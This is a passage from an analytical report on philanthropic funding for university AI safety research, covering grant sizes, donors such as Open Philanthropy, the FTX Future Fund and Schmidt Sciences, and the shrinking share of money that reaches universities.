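| Oxford | AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | Technical AI governance |
| MIT | Not named | $3,600,000 | AI trends and their effects |
| Stanford | Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | Testing computer security skills |
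| Princeton | Karthik Narasimhan | $1,045,620 | Testing software engineering skills |
| Texas | Not named | $885,000 | AI safety |
| Princeton | Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | Testing AI research skills |
| UC Berkeley | Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab | $775,000 | Not stated |
| Illinois | Not named | $615,000 | Secure audits of AI systems |
| Northeastern | David Bau | $562,128 | Interpreting language models |
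| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 | Adversarial examples |
| UC Santa Barbara | Not named | $133,402 | How people use language models |
| UC Berkeley | Not named | $100,000 | Training in finding AI systems' weaknesses |

They total $17.28 million, and Oxford and MIT account for just over half. The table is surely incomplete. It lists no grants that clearly date from late 2025 or 2026, when the funder was giving away money much faster, and it must be missing most of the grants from the 2025 call.

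The Illinois project uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With them, a company could in principle prove to an auditor that its model had passed a test without handing over the model. Daniel Kang is also at Illinois, but Open Philanthropy lists Kang himself as the recipient of $680,000 for his research on benchmarks. Neither way of counting university grants would include it, because it is a grant to an individual.

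The records list the $885,000 for Texas under global catastrophic risks, so a search of the AI category would miss it. They list a second Texas grant, for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, under AI but without an amount. Dragan's lab received another $59,400 through BERI.

Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy might drop its database because it almost duplicated Good Ventures' and generally left out money from other donors. If it did, outsiders tracing university awards from 2026 might have to rely mainly on announcements by the professors and their universities.

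### How the professors and subjects changed

Between 2017 and 2019, Open Philanthropy's project grants went to professors at four universities, two near San Francisco and two in Montreal. Its 2021 call funded 23 researchers at 20 universities, including the Technion in Israel. Only one was at Berkeley, which had received over a third of the money from the earlier project grants. Wellman was the only one of the 23 who had won a grant in FLI's competitions or received one of those earlier project grants, though Open Philanthropy had also supported Krueger's Cambridge group in 2021.

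The call therefore brought in new people, but it is harder to tell whether they kept working on safety. Bau and Kang received further funding from Open Philanthropy, and others may have received undisclosed grants.

The research subjects shifted toward language models as the technology changed. Many of the early projects involved robots or adversarial robustness. By 2021 Open Philanthropy expected applicants in two of its four directions to work with large language models, and 15 of the 24 named winners were in those directions. In 2025 every project had to study language models or produce insights that would plausibly apply to them.

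Adversarial robustness remained a topic after the change, but in a new form. In 2018, a researcher might have looked for a photograph that made a model give the wrong label. The 2025 call was for inputs that make an agent competently pursue something its developers had tried to prevent, preferably inputs that could occur in normal use. This is closer to what worries safety funders than a simple mistake such as mislabeling a photograph.

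Open Philanthropy gave the professors less freedom than the first wave of recipients. It had let Bengio's students explore their own ideas, but applicants in 2021 and 2025 had to choose from its lists or persuade it to make an exception. By then it had more definite views about which experiments were useful, and many more researchers wanted to do them.

### The programme in 2026

Coefficient Giving spent $168 million on technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to spend over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. These figures don't appear to include its work on AI policy, which may be why *AI safety funder bulletin* gives about $400 million for 2025.

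The largest new grants named in the update are for independent organisations. Resolution, a new group that will do alignment research under Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million. That is more than Open Philanthropy ever recommended directly to CHAI, FHI and the Georgetown centre combined. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, will receive $68 million over three.

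Coefficient Giving also approved a smaller grant of $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Approval came 12 days after the first conversation. The update doesn't name a host university, so for now the grant can't count as university money.

Coefficient Giving says that its work is limited mainly by staff time. The $160 million for Resolution is about as much as the technical safety team gave in 2025, when it assessed more than 200 grants. A funder short of staff rather than money has a strong reason to prefer a few big organisations to many labs that can each use perhaps $1 million. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. These changes should help professors too, but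 probably not enough to offset the advantage of large organisations.

Universities still have ways to apply. The funder has accepted proposals on AI governance since 2024 and lists legal analysis and traditional academic research among the kinds of work it would support. For technical safety, no successor to the 2025 call seems to have opened. Another may be coming, because MATS, a training programme that places people with the funder's staff, lists writing a section of a future call as a possible task on its page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in 2026, is for people who want to found ambitious new safety organisations. A professor could apply, but would presumably have to build something much larger than a lab.

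## Donors who entered after 2021

Until the end of 2021, most of the private money for AI safety research at universities came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, from Jaan Tallinn, or from donors who gave through the Future of Life Institute, such as Vitalik Buterin. The next big donor, the FTX Future Fund, started in February 2022 and collapsed that November. Some newer funders share costs with AI companies or governments, so it is harder to say how much of their funding is philanthropic.

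### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the money for the FTX Future Fund. The fund's team included Nick Beckstead, who had helped write Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. The fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023).

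The FTX Future Fund spent quickly. In its only detailed update, it reported 262 grants and investments by June, worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. Sixty of the 76 came from regrantors, people outside the fund whom it had given budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund checked their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. It usually approved them within 72 hours, so a professor who knew a regrantor could get money faster than from any other large donor at the time.

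Professors without such a contact could apply through a three-week open call. More than 1,700 people applied and 69 succeeded, about one in 25, compared with one in eight in FLI's 2015 competition. Proposals on the fund's main interests had much better odds.

The largest university safety grant in the update came from this open call, which gave Cornell University $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, with students and collaborators, to work on alignment theory in the mathematics department. The grant was about 30% of the call's AI funding and more than Liang received from Open Philanthropy in 2017.

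Students got much smaller sums. Regrantors made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 each for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. Neither count of university grants includes these, since the money went to individuals.

Howcroft counted more than $13 million in university-linked research projects announced on the fund's website, about a tenth of the June total. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had grants of over $100,000 each. But the $13 million covers every subject the fund supported, and an announcement doesn't prove that the fund paid.

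### Unpaid grants and demands for repayment

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and prosecutors accused Sam Bankman-Fried of stealing customers' money. The FTX Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter, saying they were "devastated" about the grants they had committed to and probably couldn't honour (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

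Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that hadn't arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money. He couldn't, and he left on 1 February. Krueger's group at the same university was less exposed, because it had three donors.

People who had been paid since mid-August 2022 risked having to return the money, because American bankruptcy law can require the return of payments made within 90 days of a filing. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue those who didn't. FTX didn't mention the Future Fund in the request.

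Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of grants from $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand letter by April 2023, and he expected many to wait. One student with a grant of more than $150,000 was already trying to return it.

The same student believed that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That estimate looks high, because by June the fund had made only 119 grants below $50,000 to recipients of all kinds. However, regrantors kept spending after June, and some students may have been paid through other organisations.

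The main legal risk to FTX grantees lasted two years. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a forum post by someone writing as Molly, explains that the deadline for suing them passed in November 2024, except for grantees whom FTX had already sued or who had signed an agreement to extend it. A recipient in New Zealand commented that the law there might allow six years, though he doubted anyone would hire local lawyers to pursue a small grant. Another recipient waited for the deadline to pass, then gave the whole grant to charity.

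Some institutions chose to return FTX money. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported in *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* that Stanford planned to give back everything it had received from FTX and related companies. Most of that had been for work on pandemics, so the repayment had little to do with safety research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, returned a $1.25 million grant after deducting legal and administrative costs.

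In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC called its decision about returning its grant fairly easy, because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants. A professor who had used a grant to take on doctoral students would be in that position, and could return the money only by finding it elsewhere.

### Replacement money from Open Philanthropy

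Days after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from the fund's grantees in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. It addressed the invitation to people who had never been paid and to those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors.

Open Philanthropy judged applications by the standard it used for its other grants, and it expected that standard to rise. It did not promise to replace the lost grants and warned that a sizeable share of applications might fail, though it would give some weight to keeping existing work going. The form was short, and one applicant reported that its instructions were to attach what people had sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new.

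A commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy could instead promise to cover any money grantees had to repay, which would probably cost less than replacing their grants. Open Philanthropy didn't plan to do this. Another commenter pointed out that having a rich guarantor would make it worthwhile to sue students with no savings, who would otherwise hardly be worth suing.

The university grant most clearly tied to this effort went to the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein to study how neural networks generalise to inputs they didn't see in training, and expressly linked the grant to its call for affected FTX grantees. The grant comes to about $117,000 a year, which would pay for roughly one doctoral student at the rate of Liang's 2017 grant.

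Open Philanthropy's *Cornell University AI Safety Research* describes a $342,645 grant for Levine's work on alignment and safety but doesn't connect it with FTX. It is also unclear how much Cornell received of the $1.5 million the FTX fund had promised for his work. Depending on how much the university received and kept, Levine had between $342,645, less than a quarter of the promised amount, and $1.84 million. Howcroft counts Cornell among the universities with funded researchers, but she relies on the fund's announcements, which don't show how much Cornell received.

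Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 for career transitions among affected individual grantees, not counting grants to organisations. The two university grants total $692,645, about 5% of the $13 million that Howcroft counted. The other 95% was not necessarily lost, because the fund had already paid some grants, many were for other subjects, and further replacement grants may not mention FTX.

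### Schmidt Sciences

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy founded the non-profit Schmidt Sciences in 2024. It funds several sciences, and its AI safety programme is fairly small compared with Coefficient Giving's. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), Schmidt Sciences announced funding for 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each, on ways to test large language models for errors, harm and misuse.

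The researchers also got computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and access to OpenAI's models. For some university groups, this help may be as useful as the money. Some are short of computers, as Krueger's was, and a lab that runs thousands of tests on a commercial model has to pay for every query.

The best-known recipients were Bengio at Mila, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) adds two at the University of Illinois. Open Philanthropy has supported all five except Li. Schmidt Sciences therefore seems to have done more to give established safety researchers another source of funding than to bring in new ones. But announcements tend to name famous people, and the other 22 projects could look quite different.

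Schmidt Sciences has put more money into AI2050, which asks researchers to imagine that AI has greatly benefited humanity by 2050 and to work on what would make that happen. Its fellowships go to established scholars as well as early-career researchers, so many work more like project grants than like the doctoral fellowships of FLI and Open Philanthropy.

| Programme | Awards | Budget | Average award |
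|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050, an earlier class | 25 | Up to $12 million | Up to $480,000 |
| AI Safety Science, February 2025 | 27 | $10 million | About $370,000 |
| AI2050, November 2025 | 28 | More than $18 million | More than $640,000 |

Schmidt Sciences funded the earlier class for two years. The November class has 21 early-career fellows and seven senior ones. Schmidt Sciences (2025) describes their work as building "AI scientists", making models safer and more trustworthy, and applying AI to biology and medicine. Only part of this is safety research, and building AI that does science could add to the risks that safety donors worry about. Counting all $18 million as safety funding would make the total far too high, but no breakdown by subject has been published.

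The programme's 2026 call is closer to the older donors' concerns. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* lists the call's first aim as understanding and forecasting misalignment in the most advanced systems. Researchers would try to explain why, despite their developers' safety work, models learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions, under pressure or over long interactions. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call was based on much the same concern.

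Proposals were due on 17 May 2026. Granted AI, a funding-listings site, lists awards of up to $1 million for one to three years, and of $1 million to $5 million or more for larger projects. A single $5 million award would equal half the budget of the 2025 programme. Money from this call cannot be added to any university's total until Schmidt Sciences names the recipients.

### The AI Safety Fund

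Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and helped set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The fund has a little over $10 million. Its charitable donors are Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. None seem to have published how much they gave.

The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the fund approached the first recipients itself and would hold open calls later. It also says that projects must study released versions of the most advanced general-purpose models.

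That suits research on what such models can do in practice. It would exclude Levine's alignment theory, and probably most experiments in which researchers plant a hidden fault in a small model of their own. It also keeps outside researchers away from models that companies are still developing, when a warning might be most useful.

A later group of 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, received over $5 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names four universities:

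| University | Project |
|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect biological threats that imitate natural proteins |
| Illinois | Testing the computer security risks of agents that can operate a computer |
| Morgan State | Comparing how well people do security work with and without AI tools |
| Toronto | How penalties emerge and regulate behaviour among AI agents |

The Toronto project is on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together to everyone's benefit. Some of FLI's 2018 awards were also for work on this subject. The Caltech project is mainly about biological security. The forum does not list individual grant amounts. If four universities each received the average for the 11 recipients, their total would be about $1.8 million, but that is only a guess.

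FAR AI, another of the 11, receives money from Open Philanthropy and passes it on to academics. According to *FAR.AI Grant Program*, it supports Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara, who is building automated tests for attacks on a model during and after training.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The forum is an association of the companies whose products the grantees test. A researcher who hopes for a second grant may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses those companies, though there is no sign that this has happened. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects on urgent obstacles, which is less useful to a professor who wants to support a student for several years.

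### Is company money philanthropy?

Four of the AI Safety Fund's donors are companies, which benefit when an outside laboratory finds a weakness in a model they sell. Such research also helps them answer regulators and customers. The fund's donors don't seem to get a product or patent for their money, since the fund promised to make the results public.

Counting only the share that came from Tallinn and the foundations would be fairest, but nobody knows that share. The sensible choice is to list the grants separately and leave them out of the philanthropic total. They come to $1.8 million at a guess, so excluding them hardly changes the total for the field as a whole. It matters more for a university like Morgan State, which doesn't usually receive AI safety money and would disappear from the count.

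Non-cash support raises a similar problem. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, OpenAI gave Schmidt's grantees access to its models, and Kolter, one of those grantees, sits on OpenAI's board. The cash in his grant came from a charity, so it counts as philanthropic, but his research may also depend on OpenAI's goodwill.

### The Alignment Project

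The Alignment Project's funding is even more mixed. The British government's AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since announced the first 60 awards and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

Its backers include:

- public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia
- Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Microsoft
- Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund

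Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund are newer donors in this field, but the Alignment Project doesn't show which of its awards, if any, they funded. The £27 million would average £450,000 across 60 awards, assuming the first awards used all the money.

Kolter and Bengio are both on the project's advisory board, which guides its strategy, and Schmidt Sciences says it has supported the research of both. Kolter therefore advises a programme partly funded by his own donor and by the company on whose board he sits. Such overlaps make a new fund less likely to back people whom existing donors have overlooked. However, they are hard to avoid while so few senior academics specialise in AI safety, and advising on strategy does not mean choosing who gets grants.

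Awards from the Alignment Project are best left out of the philanthropic count, as are those from the National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. A government body runs each programme, and outsiders cannot tell whose money a given professor received. A list showing the amount and funder of each Alignment Project award would make it possible to count at least part of the money.

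## What share of the money reaches universities

Universities get a small and shrinking share of the money that SFF organises. Direct grants to universities were about 21% of its first round in 2021 and 1.7% of its round in 2026. Universities got a much larger share of Open Philanthropy's money up to about 2023, roughly a fifth excluding the Georgetown policy centre and 45% including it. Outsiders can't calculate the current share because too few of Open Philanthropy's recent university grants have published amounts.

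### What goes into the fraction

The share is the money universities receive divided by some larger total. How either amount is defined can affect the share more than several years of real changes in giving.

The share of money reaching universities depends on which grants are counted. In SFF's first round in 2021, direct grants to universities were $2.05 million of $9.76 million, or 21%. The university-linked share, which also includes money that BERI received for university groups, was 33%.

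The share depends just as much on which total is used as the denominator. Open Philanthropy's three grants to Stanford and Princeton for testing AI agents come to $4.85 million. If all three date from 2024, they were 11% of what its technical safety team spent that year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on LessWrong, puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million and those of all funders at $111.2 million. The three grants are 8% of the first figure and 4% of the second.

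Comparing the grants awarded in a year with the money spent that year can give universities an impossible share. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field spent $3.28 million in 2015. FLI awarded $5.76 million to people at universities that year, which would be 176% of the total. The Centre for Effective Altruism avoided this problem by counting money when researchers spent it. It assumed that FLI's winners spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their awards in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because grants take months to get through university administration. On that schedule, the university winners spent about $2.1 million in 2016, or 32% of the field's $6.56 million.

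Long grants also distort shares calculated by award date. CHAI's five-year renewal counts entirely toward 2021, although the centre was due to keep spending it until about the end of 2025. These shares therefore exaggerate both the 2021 peak and the fall after it.

### SFF, round by round

These shares are based on the totals the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced for each round, except for the Initiative Committee's total, which is the sum of its entries in SFF's table. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

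| Round | Total | Direct | Direct share | Linked | Linked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first half | 1.82 | 0 | 0% | 0.02 | 1.1% |
| 2020, second half | 3.63 | 1.15 | 31.8% | 1.15 | 31.8% |
| 2021, first half | 9.76 | 2.05 | 21.1% | 3.20 | 32.8% |
| 2021, second half | 9.61 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 5.2% |
| 2022, first half | 8.06 | 0.59 | 7.3% | 0.59 | 7.3% |
| 2022, second half | 10.00 | 0.31 | 3.1% | 0.63 | 6.3% |
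| 2023, first half | 21.00 | 0.65 | 3.1% | 1.81 | 8.6% |
| 2023, second half | 11.67 | 0.31 | 2.6% | 0.36 | 3.1% |
| 2024, main round | 19.86 | 1.68 | 8.5% | 1.75 | 8.8% |
| 2024, hardware round | 4.10 | 1.02 | 24.8% | 1.02 | 24.8% |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | 16.61 | 0.40 | 2.4% | 0.40 | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 34.33 | 0.58 | 1.7% | 0.72 | 2.1% |
| 2026 | 63.64 | 1.05 | 1.7% | 1.44 | 2.3% |

The figures exclude the mental health degree and the biology grant. They include, as university groups, the three BERI collaborations that SFF identifies only by initials. The last two rounds include matching pledges.

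The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced a total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023, including $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded. SFF's main table doesn't seem to list the Lightspeed grants, so any that went to universities would be missing from the university share. Excluding Lightspeed from the total raises the direct share from 1.4% to 2.6%. Counting Tallinn's full $1 million to Tegmark's group at MIT would raise it further, to about 9%.

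The share varies widely from round to round, so whole years are a better guide. Direct grants to universities were 21% of the money in 2020, 11% in 2021, 5% in 2022 and 3% in 2023. They rose to 8% in 2024, then fell to 1.7% in 2025 and 2026. If Mila counts as a university group, the linked share for 2024 was 18%, almost as high as in 2021.

The later fall looks especially steep because the two largest grants in the first round of 2021, Krueger's and Critch's, made up 92% of the direct money. Without them, the share in that round would have been 1.6%, about the same as in 2026. If the two largest grants are also removed from the 2026 round, to make the comparison fair, its share drops to 0.5%.

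Universities' share of the number of grants also fell less than their share of the money. In the first round of 2021, four of the 27 recipients (15%) were universities funded directly. In 2026, seven of the 115 entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table (6%) were direct grants to universities.

Counting the Oxford China Policy Lab as an Oxford group would double the linked share, to 4.2% in 2025 and 4.8% in 2026.

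SFF's totals include money that has nothing to do with AI. In 2026, for example, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on ageing, received up to $1.36 million, more than all the direct university grants combined. An outside analysis classed 86% of the 2025 money as AI, and counting only that money raises the direct share from 1.7% to 2.0%. The change is larger for the main 2024 round. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only $13.2 million of that round as AI safety, which would raise the direct share from 8.5% to about 13%, or a little less if some of the university grants weren't for AI safety either.

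### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million. It gives no end date, but the total probably runs to about 2023. Open Philanthropy's direct university grants up to 2022 whose amounts are known, including the awards from its 2021 call, come to about $49 million, or $151 million with the Georgetown centre included.

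| Treatment of the Georgetown centre | University grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both sums | $151 million | $336 million | 45% |
| In neither sum | $49 million | $234 million | 21% |
| Only in the total | $49 million | $336 million | 15% |

The last row shows how much of the whole AI budget went to universities for something other than that centre. This is not the share of technical safety money, because the total still includes $102 million for a policy institute.

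These percentages are rough. The $49 million includes some money from the 2021 call that went to individuals and to the Allen Institute for AI, which isn't a university. It also includes CHAI's 2016 launch grant, which a total counted from 2017 may leave out, and removing that grant lowers the 21% to 19%. Open Philanthropy lists its large 2018 package for FHI outside its AI category, and adding it to both sums raises the 21% to 25%.

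The calculation doesn't work for later years. The university grants with known amounts since the 2021 call total $17.28 million. Even if all of them dated from 2025, they would equal 11% of the $157 million that the technical safety team gave that year. But the list lacks most of the awards from the 2025 call, so the true share could be higher.

FAR AI, a non-profit, received more than all of those university grants combined. Longterm Wiki (2026) records a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR AI, dated September 2025, partly to expand its technical research team. This is separate from the $12 million it received to pass on to others.

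### Estimates for the whole field

Published estimates of safety spending mostly group the money by funder or subject, so readers have to work out the universities' share from the details.

The earliest figures suggest that universities once had a large share. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, did nearly all safety work in 2014 and together spent $1.75 million. The Centre describes the research as split roughly evenly between them, so universities probably had about half the money. For 2016, the university winners of FLI grants alone account for about a third, and FHI had other funding too.

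Those estimates include companies, assuming a cost of $300,000 a year for each researcher. Several researchers had moved from FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost far more. Such moves lower universities' share of spending more than their share of the work.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts AI safety funding for 2024 at $111.2 million, based on funders' grant records, with estimates to fill gaps. A reader had earlier projected $189 million for that year. The reader included $30 million for AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, and expected FLI to give $30 million, compared with $5 million in the later count. SFF's $3.1 million in direct university grants for 2024 is 2.8% of the $111.2 million estimate and 1.6% of the $189 million projection.

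The lower total also includes $10 million from the National Science Foundation's safety programme. Universities were eligible for that money and probably received most of it. If so, a mainly public programme supplied about three times as much university money that year as SFF did. Whether to count it would then matter more than most choices about individual grants.

The same post cites a rough calculation that is much more favourable to universities, putting academia's contribution to AI safety on a par with the effective altruism movement's. The calculation includes work on transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning that academics do anyway, mostly with other funding, but discounts it heavily because much of it bears only indirectly on the most advanced AI. This is consistent with the low shares of philanthropic money, since universities could do a great deal of useful work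 while safety donors pay for very little of it.

*AI safety funder bulletin* has the most recent figures. Its estimates for 2025 total about $550 million, though some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Schmidt Sciences is the only funder it describes as focused on academic research, and its $10 million was less than 2% of the total. Its forecast for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, including $20 million from Schmidt Sciences. Most of the growth comes from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy (which advises wealthy donors) and the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI). None of the three has published enough to show what share will go to universities.

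### Why the share fell

Larger budgets account for most of the fall in universities' share of SFF's money. SFF's yearly total more than tripled between 2021 and 2026, from $19.4 million to $63.6 million, while direct university grants fell from $2.05 million to $1.05 million. If universities had received $2.05 million again in 2026, their share would still have dropped from 11% to 3%. This calculation doesn't explain why universities got none of the extra money.

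The share fell partly because donors have many more non-profits to choose from. Apollo Research, Palisade Research and Timaeus first appear in SFF's table in the second half of 2023. In 2026 SFF listed about $3 million for the three, counting matching pledges, nearly three times the total for direct university grants. Some non-profits also began inside universities. If GovAI still counted as part of Oxford, the linked share would be 4.3% in 2025 instead of 2.1%, and 3.6% in 2026 instead of 2.3%. GovAI's departure therefore accounts for a noticeable part of the decline, although the same donor continued to fund its researchers.

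Donors' judgement matters too, and SFF's tracks are the best evidence of it. The share of recommended money that went to universities differed greatly between them:

| Track | University share, 2024 | University share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Freedom | 0% | 0.3% |
| Fairness | 50% | 19% |
| Simulated average | 6% | 4% |

These are shares of each track's recommendations in the announcements for 2024 and 2025. The gap in 2024 is hard to interpret, because SFF guaranteed consideration in every track only to applications with a speculation grant. SFF lists no speculation grants for Brown, Rhode Island, Vanderbilt or Pierson's work at Berkeley, which together received most of the fairness track's university money, so the main and freedom evaluators may never have considered them.

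The comparison is fairer for 2025, when all three direct university recipients had speculation grants. Only the fairness track recommended money for Wang's lab at Cornell, for example, although the main and freedom evaluators could also have funded it. A shortage of university applicants therefore can't explain the difference between the tracks.

The table also helps explain the drop from 2024 to 2025. The main and freedom tracks gave universities almost nothing in either year, so they can't have caused it. The fairness track gave universities $1.13 million in 2024 and $341,000 in 2025, while its budget shrank from 12% of all recommendations to 5%. It isn't clear how far the track's evaluators changed their minds, because only Irene Solaiman is known to have served in both years. The other two evaluators in 2024 were anonymous.

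The evidence on Open Philanthropy's judgement is less direct. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding*, another LessWrong post, sorted the funder's technical grants by subject. Evaluations and benchmarks received about two-thirds of the 2024 money. Funding for all other work fell 83%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The projection was probably too low. Berger reports that about $25 million of the team's $46 million went to benchmarks, which leaves up to $21 million for other work, a drop of about two-thirds from 2022.

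A professor who studied the inner workings of neural networks would have found much less money at Open Philanthropy in 2024 than in 2022. This change in the topics it funded may not have hurt universities as a group, since professors also received large grants for benchmarks. The funder was still open to newcomers. In 2025, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited applications from people who had barely thought about its topics, and reported that many researchers had recently moved into safety and done useful work.

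The number of university applicants may have fallen, but there is little evidence either way. SFF doesn't publish its applicants by type of institution, and Coefficient Giving hasn't done so for the 2025 call. Professors might apply less often if Schmidt Sciences or a government programme already funds them, or if they think SFF mainly wants non-profits. The second reason would be hard to distinguish from the donors' own judgement, because a few years of rejections can discourage later applicants.

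Faster hiring outside universities is a plausible explanation, especially for the largest grants. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism warned that new university centres would hold back the field's spending if they hired slowly, and FHI later left much of its biggest grant unspent. A professor can supervise only so many students, whereas a non-profit can plan to double its staff. This matters more as funders try to give away larger sums with few people. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, the OpenAI Foundation has two staff members for the $250 million it may give to AI safety in 2026. But hiring speed can't explain why the main and freedom tracks gave nothing to Wang's lab in 2025. The lab's whole award was $170,000, which a lab could spend on a single researcher.

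SFF probably already has the data to separate most of these explanations. The first figures to check are how many universities applied in each round and how much they requested. If universities' share of requests fell as fast as their share of grants, the cause lies with the applicants. If they kept requesting as much but received less, the cause lies with the evaluators or stronger competition.

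The evaluators' curves could then narrow down the possible explanations. If the curves for university labs start lower than they did in 2021, the evaluators have come to think less of the labs' work. If they start as high but drop steeply after the first $200,000, the evaluators doubt that a lab can use more, which would fit the explanation about hiring. If the curves haven't changed, better non-profits have outcompeted the universities for funding. A list of every 2025 Coefficient Giving grant, with its payee, amount and length, would be enough to calculate the universities' share, but not to explain it.

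## Grant sizes and dependence on a few recipients and donors

A typical grant for one professor's research is about $300,000, enough to support a doctoral student for nearly three years. A few universities receive most of the money. Berkeley has received more than any other except Georgetown, whose policy centre is a special case. Donors are even more concentrated than recipients. Moskovitz and Tuna have provided nearly four-fifths of the money that outsiders can trace to a particular university, excluding Georgetown.

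### How large the grants are

These figures leave out matching pledges:

| Form of grant | Period | Number | Median | Range | Median per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI competition, projects only | 2015 | 32 | $130,000 | $20,000 to $343,000 | About $60,000 for many |
| FLI competition | 2018 | 10 | $222,000 | $78,000 to $276,000 | Not stated |
| Open Philanthropy, centres | 2016–2019 | 5 | $5.56 million | $200,000 to $55 million | $2.6 million |
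| Open Philanthropy, centres | 2021 | 3 | $11.96 million | $8 million to $38.92 million | $2.39 million and $12.97 million |
| Open Philanthropy, projects | 2017–2019 | 6 | $1.24 million | $800,000 to $1.6 million | $366,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, projects | 2021 | 12 | $330,000 | $250,000 to $1.5 million | $110,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, projects | 2022–2025 | 21 | $562,000 | $39,000 to $3.39 million | $281,000 |
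| SFF, direct | 2019–2020 | 5 | $125,000 | $40,000 to $779,000 | Not stated |
| SFF, direct | 2021–2023 | 11 | $274,000 | $11,000 to $1 million | Not stated |
| SFF, direct | 2024–2026 | 21 | $233,000 | $5,000 to $512,000 | Not stated |
| SFF, through BERI | 2020–2021 | 6 | $309,000 | $20,000 to $498,000 | Not stated |
| SFF, through BERI | 2022–2026 | 9 | $150,000 | $52,000 to $631,000 | Not stated |
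| Open Philanthropy fellowships, class averages | 2018–2022 | 5 classes | $200,000 per fellow | $167,000 to $291,000 | $50,000 plus tuition |

Some of the yearly figures are uncertain because only three of the 21 project grants since 2022 have a known length, and a few have no published date. The table leaves out the awards from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call because only their total is public. Those awards averaged perhaps $600,000 to $700,000 each over two years.

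The median grant for Open Philanthropy's projects fell by almost three-quarters in 2021 and then partly recovered, mostly because of grants for benchmarks. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists three from the second half of 2024: $1,721,079 to the University of Maryland for a test of language models' computer security skills, $739,866 to Berkeley for a test of their software engineering, and $517,693 to Cambridge in America for a test of their data science. The largest benchmark grant, $3,390,000 for a Berkeley test of how well AI can attack computer systems, followed in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

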